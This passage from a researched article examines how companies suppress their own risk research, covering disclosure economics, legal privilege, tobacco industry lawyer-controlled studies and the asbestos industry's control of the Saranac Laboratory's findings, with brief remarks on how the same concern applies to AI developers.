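# Suppression of companies' own risk research, and how likely it is at AI developers

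## What counts as suppressing risk research, and why a company would do it

A company suppresses risk research when it has, or could easily get, evidence that its product does harm and keeps that evidence from people who could act on it. The best-documented cases come from the tobacco and asbestos industries. Journalists, prosecutors and plaintiffs have made related accusations against Exxon, General Motors and Meta, and the companies dispute some of them. The same concern now arises with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies run many of the tests on their own models, and outsiders often learn the results only if the developer publishes them.

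Risk research here means studies, tests or incident investigations that a company carries out or pays for and that bear on whether its product does harm. A company can suppress such research in three ways. Outright suppression means destroying a finding, forbidding its publication or keeping it secret. For example, a solvent maker's laboratory finds liver damage in rats, and management locks the report away. Soft suppression means weakening a finding's effect by minimising, rewording, delaying or selectively reporting it. The solvent maker might publish the rat study but describe the product as "well tolerated" in the summary and put the liver results in an appendix. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to study a risk so that there is no finding to disclose. The solvent maker might hear that its workers feel ill and cancel the rat study.

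Strategic ignorance is by far the hardest form of suppression to prove. A locked-away report can turn up, and a reader can compare a softened summary with the data, but a cancelled study looks the same whether the company feared the answer or wanted to save money. Companies also don't choose every gap in their knowledge. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the law professor Wagner (1997) separated questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, for instance, would take three million dosed animals and three million more for comparison. A company could fairly be blamed for skipping an ordinary rat study, but not for skipping an experiment of that size.

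Ordinary trade secrecy is not suppression if outsiders still learn that the risk exists and roughly how large it is. A company that hides its solvent's recipe but reports that the solvent damages the liver meets this test. So does an AI developer that announces that its model can help someone build a weapon but leaves out the instructions. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, by the accounting scholar Dye, defines proprietary information as information whose release reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. That definition is too broad to serve as the test, because news of liver damage also reduces the solvent maker's cash flows. Waiting for peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before a journal prints it, can take many months. This is not suppression either, provided the company acts on the finding in the meantime and warns anyone in danger. If the company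 picks the slow route in order to keep selling, the delay becomes soft suppression.

### Why silence should not pay

According to a well-known economic argument, companies should be expected to disclose what they know without being forced to. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box of zero to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the seller keeps quiet, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by announcing "at least three". If the seller announces "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with what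 they hear, and the seller does best to give the true number.

Economists call this process unravelling. The best of the silent sellers discloses its product's quality to escape suspicion, then the next best does the same, until only the seller with the worst possible product has nothing to gain by disclosing. Grossman showed that the argument also holds for a monopolist, which matters because a new product often has only one maker.

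Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about a product but cannot misreport any. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything. This result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. The second condition is more likely to fail for risk research, because a buyer of solvent, for example, does not know whether anyone ever tested it on rats.

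### Why it often does

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. One answer is that investors know managers may have nothing to report. According to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University teaching slides, investors therefore can't assume that silence means the worst news, and some managers with bad news take advantage of this by staying silent.

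Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, carried this over to dangerous products. In their model each firm can pay to learn the expected harm from its product, h. Buyers see neither h nor whether the firm has looked. Write E(h) for the average harm across all products and E(h|N) for the harm that buyers expect from a firm that discloses nothing. A firm that has learned h reveals it only if h is lower than E(h|N), and the buyers' expectation must satisfy

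E(h|N) = q · E(h) + (1 − q) · E(h | h ≥ E(h|N))

where q is the share of silent firms that truly know nothing. Silence still looks bad, since E(h|N) is higher than E(h), but it no longer looks as bad as possible.

In an invented example, products' harm varies evenly between 0 and 100, and three quarters of firms test their products. Buyers then expect a silent firm's product to have a harm of about 67. Firms that tested and found a harm above 67 stay silent, and they make up a quarter of all firms. Another quarter are silent because they never tested. So half of the silent firms are hiding a bad result, and a firm whose product has a harm of 95 can sell it to buyers who expect 67. In Polinsky and Shavell's phrase, the firms hiding bad results "ride on the coattails" of the firms that never tested.

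A legal duty to disclose, the obvious remedy, discourages testing. A firm that must publish bad results benefits less from testing, and an untested firm benefits because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding something. Polinsky and Shavell proved that a duty to disclose can leave society better or worse off, and they could not find a simple condition for telling which. The exception in their model is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Buyers who know they will be fully compensated do not care about the risk, so disclosure rules make no difference to them.

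Buyers are also less suspicious than the theory needs them to be. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory with 324 people. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it. Most senders with a 2 withheld it, which earned them more because receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Over 45 rounds, players reached the behaviour the theory predicts only when they swapped roles and learned the true number after every round. An illness that appears decades after exposure gives a buyer almost no feedback, so the laboratory result probably understates the problem for such risks.

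Liability should correct some of this, since a company that will have to pay for harm has a reason to find out about it. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) argued that strict liability leads a company to gather the best amount of information about risk. Wagner objected that this assumes victims can prove their case without the company's own research. In lawsuits over toxic products, victims must produce scientific research showing that the product can cause their injury, and usually only the manufacturer has the money and access to do that research. A manufacturer that does none can generally avoid liability, while one that tests and finds a danger has produced evidence for its opponents. Wagner described this as immunity for ignorance combined with a penalty for knowledge. Some courts excuse a company whose testing met the best standard of its day,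 but others refuse to, and plaintiffs typically choose where to sue.

Wagner's evidence is suggestive but old. In 1984, the National Research Council found enough data to at least partly assess the health hazards of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which US law required companies to test, but of only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the law, because people take drugs on purpose and companies might have tested them more anyway. Wagner acknowledged that the argument applies only to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. When an injury is immediate, or so rare that it points to a single product, victims can often prove the cause without the company's files. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, claimed more broadly that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling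 the research that plaintiffs depend on.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company sells a product that has a 20% chance of being harmful. A study to find out whether it is harmful costs 1, and fixing a harmful product costs 60. If the product is harmful and the company doesn't fix it, there is a 30% chance that victims prove the harm without internal documents, in which case the company pays 100. If the company hid a finding of harm and someone leaks it, the company pays 400, because juries and regulators punish a cover-up much more heavily than a mistake.

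| What the company does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 | 6 |
| Tests, and fixes any harm it finds | 1 + 0.2 × 60 | 13 |
| Tests and hides, with a 10% chance of a leak | 1 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 100) | 14.4 |
| Tests and hides, with a 5% chance of a leak | 1 + 0.2 × (0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 100) | 10.7 |

Never testing is the cheapest policy. Once a company has a bad result, hiding it costs less than fixing the product only if the chance of a leak is below about 8%. (With a leak chance of p, hiding costs 400p + 30(1 − p), and fixing costs 60.) Even if nothing ever leaked, testing and hiding would cost 7, compared with 6 for never testing. So a company that expects to hide bad results does better not to test, and one that is hiding a bad result probably tested for some other reason: it needed the data to design the product, a regulator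 asked, or its own scientists were curious.

The 30% chance that victims could prove the harm without the company's documents matters as much as the chance of a leak. If it were above 65%, testing and fixing would be the cheapest policy whatever the chance of a leak. Shavell's conclusion fits cases where victims' chance of proving the harm is high, but Wagner objects that it is low for slow, ambiguous harms.

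The example leaves out that a clean result helps sell the product, which is a reason to test. It also leaves out that the company would pay for the study and the fix this year, while the lawsuit may come in twenty years, which is a reason not to. Wagner cited earlier work on managers who put off safety spending and reasonably expect to have another job, perhaps at another company, by the time the consequences appear.

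A legal duty to test, with an expected penalty of 10 for ignoring it, raises the cost of never testing from 6 to 16, making it the most expensive policy. If hidden results have a 10% chance of leaking, the company's cheapest policy is to test and fix, at 13. If the chance is 5%, its cheapest policy is to test and hide the results, at 10.7, whereas without the duty it would not have tested. A duty to disclose, on its own, makes hiding riskier but leaves the cost of never testing at 6, so the company still doesn't test. A legislature that wants companies to fix the risks therefore needs both duties, or a duty to test and a high enough chance that hidden results leak.

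In practice, duties to test tend to be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell noted that US bicycle makers had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and that mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for smoke toxicity.

### Discovery, privilege and the crime-fraud exception

The leak in the example could come from a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger. In the United States, it could also come through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents and witnesses must answer questions under oath. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has to consider that outsiders may read its research.

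The main legal protection is attorney-client privilege, which lets clients speak frankly to their lawyers by allowing them to withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice from courts and opponents. The leading case for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Auditors had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, was paying foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent a questionnaire to managers abroad and interviewed staff, and the company reported the payments to the authorities. When the tax authority demanded the answers to the questionnaire, Upjohn refused. An appeals court had limited the privilege to the senior people who direct a company's response to legal advice, because it feared that a wider rule would create a broad "zone of silence". The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that junior and middle-ranking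 staff often know the facts a lawyer needs, so the privilege should protect their answers too.

The Court answered the worry about silence by holding that privilege covers what an employee told the lawyer, but not the facts the employee knows. It quoted with approval a Wisconsin ruling that "a party cannot conceal a fact merely by revealing it to his lawyer". The tax authority was free to question Upjohn's staff itself, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. Similarly, if an opponent asked the solvent maker's toxicologist what happened to the rats' livers, the toxicologist would have to answer under oath, but could withhold a memo to the company's lawyer about it.

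An opponent in court still has a good deal of work to do to get the facts. In September 2025 a former deputy sheriff in Colorado, who was suing over her employer's response to her hearing disability, asked for the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her claim, arguing that they were mostly factual. The court refused because she could question the witnesses directly, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' bulletin *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025). That works if the plaintiff knows whom to ask and what about, which is easier in a dispute over one person's job than over a study that nobody outside the company has heard of. Copying in a lawyer does not make an ordinary laboratory report privileged. A study that a lawyer orders so as to give legal advice has a better claim to privilege, and tobacco companies took advantage of this by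 putting research under their lawyers' control.

The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. The opponent doesn't have to prove the fraud first, only give the judge a solid reason to suspect one, and the judge can then read the disputed documents in private before ruling. Because the exception depends on the client's purpose, the privilege can be lost even if the lawyer knew nothing about it. A company that asks its lawyer how to defend itself over a study it hid years ago keeps the privilege, but it may lose it if it asks how to go on hiding the study while telling customers that its solvent is safe. Courts have had to make this distinction in litigation over Meta's research on young users.

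## Tobacco companies: research placed under lawyers' control

Cigarette companies were the first to use attorney-client privilege on a large scale to keep scientific research out of court. For about four decades they publicly questioned whether smoking causes disease, although by the end of the 1950s many of their own scientists had accepted that it does. The companies' lawyers chose some of the studies the industry funded and looked for ways to pass off others as legal papers. The companies denied committing fraud, but a federal judge ruled against them in 2006, and an appeals court upheld most of that ruling in 2009.

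### A public promise to do research

In the early 1950s, laboratory and population studies by several groups of researchers linked smoking to disease. In December 1953, the heads of the largest US cigarette companies met in New York to agree on a response, and hired the public relations adviser John W. Hill. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them to support science instead of shunning it, and to use it to sow doubt.

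On January 4, 1954, the major tobacco companies except Liggett published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in many newspapers. They questioned the theory that smoking causes lung cancer and called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a joint body, later named the Council for Tobacco Research. They said a scientist of national repute would run it and a board of independent scientists would advise it.

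Much of what outsiders know about the council comes from a lawsuit that the state of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota filed in 1994. Mark Gehan, the lawyer who handled disputes over evidence for the judge as special master, set out both sides' evidence at length in *Report of Special Master* (1997). Between 1954 and 1996 the council gave about $282 million to some 1,100 outside scientists. Some of them reported links between smoking and lung cancer or emphysema, and Gehan found no evidence that the council had ever stopped a grant holder from publishing. He also accepted the companies' argument that the advisory board had not awarded its grants to provide cover for the industry.

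People inside the industry complained instead that the council avoided the main question. In 1958, Liggett staff told visiting British scientists that almost none of the projects it supported related directly to smoking and lung cancer. In 1970, Philip Morris's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, wrote to the company's president that "we are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegations" against smoking. In 1974, Lorillard's research director, Alexander Spears, told his chief executive that the industry had picked its joint research for purposes such as public relations and "position for litigation".

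These complaints are compatible with Gehan's finding about the board. Every grant holder could do honest work, and the programme could still help the companies if few grant holders studied whether cigarettes cause cancer. (The pathologist Emanuel Rubin, in an affidavit for the companies, defended the council's move towards basic biology as good science. Gehan left it to the trial to settle whether the research was enough.)

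### Private belief and public denial

The British scientists who visited the US industry in 1958 found that all but one of the people they met accepted that smoking causes lung cancer, if "cause" meant a chain of events in which smoking was an indispensable link. Gehan's report contains many later examples of the same gap between what company scientists and consultants wrote and what the industry told the public.

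| Inside the industry | In public |
|---|---|
| 1962: Alan Rodgman, an R.J. Reynolds scientist, called the evidence against cigarette smoke "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". | 1962: The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, announced that science did not know the causes of cancer. |
| 1964: Wakeham saw "little basis for disputing" the Surgeon General's first report, which found that smoking causes lung cancer in men. | 1965: An industry spokesman told a Minnesota newspaper that the link was still unproved. |
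| 1976: S.J. Green of British American Tobacco (BAT) wrote that the industry had "retreated behind impossible demands" for proof. | 1977: A Tobacco Institute pamphlet answered "No" to the question of whether the Surgeon General had established that smoking causes cancer. |
| 1982: Francis Roe, a BAT consultant, found the industry's position "short of credibility". | 1983: R.J. Reynolds advertised that the issue was "an open controversy". |

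The companies answered that a statistical association does not prove a cause. P.N. Lee, writing for BAT in 1979, explained why this was a poor reply. Heavy smokers had at least 20 times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so another factor could explain the difference only if it was at least as strongly linked to lung cancer and closely associated with smoking. Lee called it "blatantly unscientific" that the Tobacco Institute had suggested other factors without checking whether any of them met this standard.

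In Minnesota the companies also asked Gehan to find that they had long publicly acknowledged the association between smoking and disease. He refused, because the press release and letter they cited mentioned the association only while casting doubt on the cause.

In 1980 BAT considered admitting that smoking causes disease, because almost no independent scientist or doctor believed its denials. One consideration against this was the "severe constraint of the American legal position". Taylor's *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform* describes a 1970 letter that shows the same worry. David Hardy, an outside lawyer, wrote to the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, BAT's US subsidiary, about litigation risks. He warned about comments that seemed to show staff believed smoking was a health hazard, because a plaintiff could use them to argue that the company knew of the danger.

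Staff at Brown & Williamson and BAT studied nicotine's effects on the body from 1962 to 1984, according to *Nicotine and addiction* (1995). In 1963 Addison Yeaman, then Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

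### How lawyers took charge of the research

Taylor wrote that from 1964 the companies' top in-house lawyers met as a Committee of Counsel and took control of finding scientists to do research and to testify. British scientists who visited that year reported that the committee "determines the high policy of the industry on all smoking and health matters", including research, and answered directly to the company presidents. It also cleared papers such as the annual report by the council's scientific director.

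The committee's main tool was the "special project", which the council administered from about 1966 to 1990. Lawyers defending the companies chose studies because the likely results would help the companies in lawsuits, before Congress or with regulators. The council's scientific director checked the proposals for scientific merit, but the independent advisory board did not review them. The council paid for the studies from a separate budget, and the lawyers decided whether to renew the funding. Researchers could publish their work with a note describing it as a special project of the council.

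The companies defended these projects with affidavits from researchers, who swore that nobody had interfered with their work. Gehan accepted that the researchers were free to publish, and he found no evidence that results were false or that special projects were used to hide findings. He objected to how the lawyers chose the studies, and saw no evidence that they had ever meant a special project to produce results unfavourable to the industry. He also thought that only an insider would have understood the printed note, so other readers would assume that the neutral board had sponsored the work.

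Selection of this kind can mislead people even if every study is sound. Suppose lawyers fund ten good studies of air pollution, heredity and stress as causes of lung cancer, and none of smoking. Someone who read all ten would overestimate how much lung cancer is due to causes other than smoking.

The companies claimed privilege over the lawyers' discussions of which special projects to fund and why, but not over the projects' results. Gehan pointed out that if research directors had made the same choices, plaintiffs could have obtained the paperwork through discovery.

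The companies also appear to have agreed not to do certain research themselves. In 1968 Wakeham referred to a "gentlemans agreement" that the companies would not run biological experiments on smoke in their own laboratories. According to a 1970 memo by D.G. Felton, a BAT scientist, the president of Philip Morris had learned that R.J. Reynolds was doing such work and complained to Reynolds's president. Reynolds then abruptly closed its biological section. In 1980 Robert Seligman, a Philip Morris research executive, sent Lorillard a list headed "Subjects To Be Avoided", which included new tests for whether substances cause cancer and attempts to relate human disease to smoking.

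This is unusually direct evidence of strategic ignorance. It also shows how an industry can block unravelling, because if no company tests its cigarettes, none has to fear a better-tested rival. However, companies did not fully keep to the agreement, and Wakeham mentioned it because he suspected others of increasing their biological work.

Edwin Jacob, the council's long-time lawyer, wrote that the companies had expected research to support their view, but paid outsiders to do it because they believed critics would discount in-house studies or accuse them of suppressing the results. Gehan thought it "improbable" that each company had independently decided against doing significant research of its own.

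Research done abroad also posed a problem, because US plaintiffs could demand reports that BAT in Britain had sent to Brown & Williamson. In November 1979 Kendrick Wells, a Brown & Williamson lawyer, proposed bringing scientific information under attorney-client privilege. Under his plan, BAT would send documents without trying to separate those prepared for litigation from the rest. In 1985 Wells recommended that staff pull biological research reports from the files as "deadwood", box them up and make no notes about it.

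This kind of labelling has a weak legal basis. Gehan sampled Liggett's "science" documents and found that most were cover letters for information the research department had sent to the company's lawyers. He concluded that they had never been privileged. Still, a weak claim helps a company if a court takes years to examine the document.

Lawyers may also have influenced the wording of research. The Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted* reported that the plaintiffs at the 1998 Minnesota trial produced a document proposing that authors rewrite "those sections which appear objectionable" as an alternative to invalidating reports. Scott Appleton, a Brown & Williamson scientist, testified that he saw nothing inappropriate in lawyers advising on reports, especially ambiguous ones. The defence lawyer David Bernick complained that the plaintiffs were taking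 documents out of context.

Some scientists resented the arrangement. In 1978 Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the council's advisory board, suggested renaming the council the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". There is less evidence about how much lawyers influenced the board's own grants. From 1978 to 1982 the council's lawyers reviewed proposals on how nicotine affects the central nervous system. The council's witnesses swore that the lawyers' advice concerned antitrust law. Gehan read the privileged details in private and found no other evidence that lawyers had influenced which studies the board's programme funded.

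### DeNoble's rats

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, in April 1980. He later testified for the US government about his work at the company, in his *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*. Philip Morris wanted a substitute for nicotine that would act on the brain in the same way without harming the heart and blood vessels. To compare candidates, DeNoble needed a test of how rewarding nicotine was.

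His team connected each rat to a pump that could deliver a drug into a vein, and put the rat in a chamber with two levers, one that did nothing and a second that delivered a dose. If a rat presses the second lever more and more often and keeps doing so, the drug is a "reinforcer", something the animal will work to get. The National Institute on Drug Abuse used the same basic procedure to test whether drugs were likely to be abused.

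Other researchers had already published at least three studies of rats giving themselves nicotine, but they had used food to induce the behaviour, so it was hard to tell whether the rats wanted the nicotine. DeNoble's team avoided the need for food by delivering each dose in 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats pressed a lever for nicotine, and they pressed more often when the team cut the dose.

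The team then found that nicotine's reward came from its action in the brain. Rats did not give themselves nicotine after receiving mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain. They still did after receiving hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only outside the brain and spinal cord.

The study did not prove that nicotine is addictive. It used 18 rats, which DeNoble considered a large number for such work. The rats worked harder for cocaine than for nicotine, though DeNoble noted that alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats. He had told managers in memos that a reinforcer is not necessarily addictive.

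A few months before Philip Morris approved the paper, DeNoble presented the work at headquarters in New York, where Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". The company approved the paper in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review and scheduled it for September. In early 1983 lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its files. In July, DeNoble's managers told him to withdraw the paper. He could not recall the exact reason but thought they had called the work sensitive and the timing wrong.

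The company preferred another of his results. Rats that had received nicotine regularly showed no change in behaviour when the team stopped giving it to them, which suggested that they were not physically dependent. DeNoble's manager, Jim Charles, called this result "most important for PM and the industry" in a March 1983 memo. DeNoble testified that it was the only study the company encouraged him to publish. By promoting this result while blocking the lever-pressing paper, the company reported its research selectively.

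In November 1983 the company's president, Shep Pollack, visited the laboratory with Fred Newman, a company lawyer. According to DeNoble, Pollack asked whether the result meant that nicotine was addicting, and Newman told DeNoble not to answer. On April 5, 1984, Charles ordered DeNoble to stop all experiments and kill the animals. DeNoble testified that the explanation was that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When DeNoble returned the next week to open a safe, the equipment and data were gone, although copies of his formal reports had been sent to the company's central files.

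DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. In 1985 the company refused to let him publish. In 1986 he and his colleague Paul Mele presented some of the work at conferences anyway and submitted two papers. A company lawyer sent two warning letters, the second threatening action over any further breach. By then one paper, on where nicotine acts in the brain, had gone to press. DeNoble withdrew the lever-pressing paper for the second time, and no journal published it.

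In 1994 Representative Henry Waxman released the paper. The Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine* reports that Philip Morris responded that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that he had published some nicotine studies, but it would not discuss this paper. Waxman conceded that the company probably had no legal duty to publish.

Documents support parts of DeNoble's account, including the refusal of permission, the warning letters and a memo restricting his reports to senior managers. His account of the conversations with Newman and of why the laboratory was closed rests mainly on his memory. The withdrawal alone counts as outright suppression, because the company forbade publication of a finding that had passed peer review. Its main effect was probably delay, since in 1988, five years after the paper should have appeared, the Surgeon General concluded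 that nicotine is addictive.

### How outsiders got the documents

The first big breach of the industry's secrecy was a leak. *Conspiracy Theory Tobacco Litigation* (1997) recounts how Brown & Williamson sued Merrell Williams, who had worked for a law firm that represented it, for allegedly removing secret documents. By 1994 copies had reached Congress, journalists and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Glantz and colleagues introduced the documents to doctors in *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), part of a series in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), in the same series, used them to examine how lawyers had selected research projects.

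Outsiders learned from the leak what to look for, but the companies could still claim privilege over the rest of their files. In 1992 a federal judge in New Jersey had used the crime-fraud exception to strip privilege from some industry documents, but an appeals court threw out the order on other grounds.

The plaintiffs in Minnesota got further. Liggett had settled with them, but the other companies argued that they shared a joint privilege over Liggett's documents, which Liggett could not waive alone. Gehan agreed, so the plaintiffs needed the crime-fraud exception. In May 1997 the judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, ruled that they had made a sufficient initial case for it, and in July the companies had three days of hearings to rebut that case.

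Gehan agreed with the companies that the plaintiffs had to show that fraudulent conduct was more likely than not, a stricter test than courts often apply. He rejected their argument that the plaintiffs also had to prove every element of traditional fraud, including that someone had relied on a false statement, because a Minnesota consumer law did not require this. He counted failing to do proper safety research, and failing to warn customers of bad results, as fraudulent conduct for this purpose. This broad reading was important to the outcome because much of the case concerned research the companies had not done.

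Gehan found that the lawyers' control of research, combined with the companies' public denials, met the test. He sorted the Liggett documents into 14 groups, read samples from them, and recommended upholding the privilege for nine, which covered matters such as responses to regulators, cigarette additives and ongoing lawsuits. The five groups that lost protection included the special projects, the science documents and public statements.

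In April 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to stop the handover of about 39,000 documents that the companies had tried to withhold. The companies settled with Minnesota the next month for more than $6 billion. BAT's British company then opposed the court's release of documents under the settlement and lost two appeals, according to *Evidence (Attorney-Client Privilege)*. In a related dispute, an English appeal court rejected a blanket claim of privilege over what one of the company's former solicitors might know about its alleged concealment.

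### The 2006 judgment and the archive

The US government sued the main companies in 1999 under a civil racketeering law, which lets courts act against organisations that carry out repeated fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that the companies argued their conduct had sometimes been questionable but never fraudulent, and that prosecutors had ignored improvements. Their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) also argued that the government had failed to meet the law's specific requirements.

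After a nine-month trial without a jury, Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. She devoted separate sections to the special projects and to accounts that lawyers used to pay scientists. In a passage that appears in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she accused the lawyers of vetting research papers, hiding their links to friendly witnesses, carrying out document destruction policies and making baseless claims of privilege. She called their conduct a "sad and disquieting chapter" in the legal profession's history.

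While hearing the case, Kessler fined Philip Morris and its parent company $2.75 million in 2004 after eleven executives failed to preserve emails, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's list of rulings.

In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously upheld the finding of liability and nearly all the remedies. They rejected the companies' argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected their statements, because that right does not protect fraud. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

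The government had sought $130 billion from the companies for a programme to help smokers quit, then cut its overall demand to $14.5 billion. Kessler ordered them to pay neither amount. She required them to publish corrective statements and keep their internal documents open to the public, and barred them from rebuilding the joint research bodies they had already dissolved under a 1998 settlement with the states. In a 2011 order, she set the document requirement to end in 2021, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris* (2011).

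Researchers are still finding new things in the millions of tobacco industry documents that are now public. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* describes how the companies recruited scientists in the region to play down the harm from second-hand smoke, and paid them through the law firm Covington & Burling. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, published in 2022, traces industry funding for studies that played down the harm of smoke to people in inner-city housing.

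The archive is a biased sample of what the companies knew, because lawyers had years to remove papers and much of what remains is there because of lawsuits. The European Environment Agency has pointed out that it is still far more than outsiders have for most industries. The tobacco industry therefore probably looks worse than industries that behaved similarly but never had to open their files.

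## Asbestos companies: sponsors who controlled what laboratories published

Nine asbestos companies began paying a laboratory to study their product eighteen years before the tobacco companies publicly promised to fund independent research. Under the terms, the asbestos companies owned the results. The laboratory's director later found tumours in mice that had breathed asbestos dust, and after his death the sponsors had the finding cut from the report. Researchers and lawyers still argue about how much this harmed workers, because other scientists were publishing evidence of the same dangers.

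Asbestos is a group of heat-resistant, fibrous minerals that manufacturers used in insulation, textiles and brake linings. Breathing the dust can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as well as lung cancer and mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

### The Simpson letters and the Metropolitan Life study

According to *Report of Barry I. Castleman*, an expert report for a lawsuit filed in 2018, American workers with dust diseases brought a growing number of lawsuits during the 1930s. In January 1935, about 250 people from more than 50 industries met to discuss the threat.

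That September, an editor at *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to print an article on asbestosis. "Always you have requested that for certain obvious reasons we publish nothing", she wrote, in a letter quoted in a 1978 news report reposted by Common Dreams (2024). Five days later, on October 1, Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the leading asbestos manufacturer. He praised the magazine's past silence and added, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".

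In the same sentence, Simpson also reminded Brown that British trade magazines had run articles on asbestosis and dust control, according to the fuller text in *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's collection of company letters. Castleman reports that *Asbestos* itself had described the disease in March 1930. So the letters are good evidence that a company asked a magazine to stay silent and that it did, but they don't show that asbestosis was a secret.

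The asbestos industry also requested a study that the U.S. Public Health Service published. Anthony Lanza and colleagues at the insurer Metropolitan Life examined asbestos workers and reported in 1935 that 53% of those with three or more years of exposure had asbestosis. Science for the People's *Asbestos* objected that government publication gave official standing to work that the industry had funded and that was biased in its favour.

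The History of Asbestos Podcast, sponsored by a law firm for asbestos victims, reports that Johns-Manville's lawyers got Lanza to cut a sentence warning that asbestosis could be fatal even without complications. If so, this was soft suppression. Lanza's readers could still learn how common the disease was, but not that it could kill without another illness such as tuberculosis. Readers of the British journal *Tubercle* already knew, because a factory inspector had reported there in 1933 and 1934 that workers who died with asbestosis died at an average age of 41.

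### A contract that covered the results

The Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York studied lung disease, and its director, the pathologist Leroy Gardner, was a leading authority on mineral dusts. The laboratory began exposing animals to asbestos in 1928, and Gardner published early results in 1931.

In November 1936 nine companies, including Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan, agreed to pay for more experiments, at about $5,000 a year. According to The History of Asbestos Podcast's *The Saranac Coverup*, their letter made the results the "property of those advancing the required funds" and allowed publication only "if deemed desirable". A sponsor's letter from 1948 describes ownership of the results in almost the same words, and Schepers (1995) wrote in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* that Gardner lacked his sponsors' permission to publish.

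Under such an agreement, the scientist can do honest work and nobody has to falsify anything, because the sponsors read the results and decide which ones to release. The arrangement did not stop all publication, since in 1942 Gardner published a preliminary report on how different animals reacted to asbestos. The question of who may release a result also arises when AI developers set terms for the independent bodies that test their models.

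A sponsor could also limit what a study could find. The glass company Owens-Illinois paid Saranac to find out whether dust from Kaylo, an insulation that was about 15% asbestos, would harm its staff or customers. The laboratory killed groups of animals every three months to see how early any damage began, so very few lived to the age when cancer was likely. Schepers, who later directed the laboratory, thought this was a sensible way to give early warning. The results he published in 1955 included abnormal cell growth in the lungs, but the study could not have settled whether Kaylo caused cancer.

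### Gardner's mice

Gardner did not set out to study cancer either. Some of his mice breathed chrysotile, the most widely used type of asbestos, and he made handwritten notes on 11 of them. Schepers later published the notes.

| What Gardner noted | Number of mice |
|---|---|
| Lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen | 1 |
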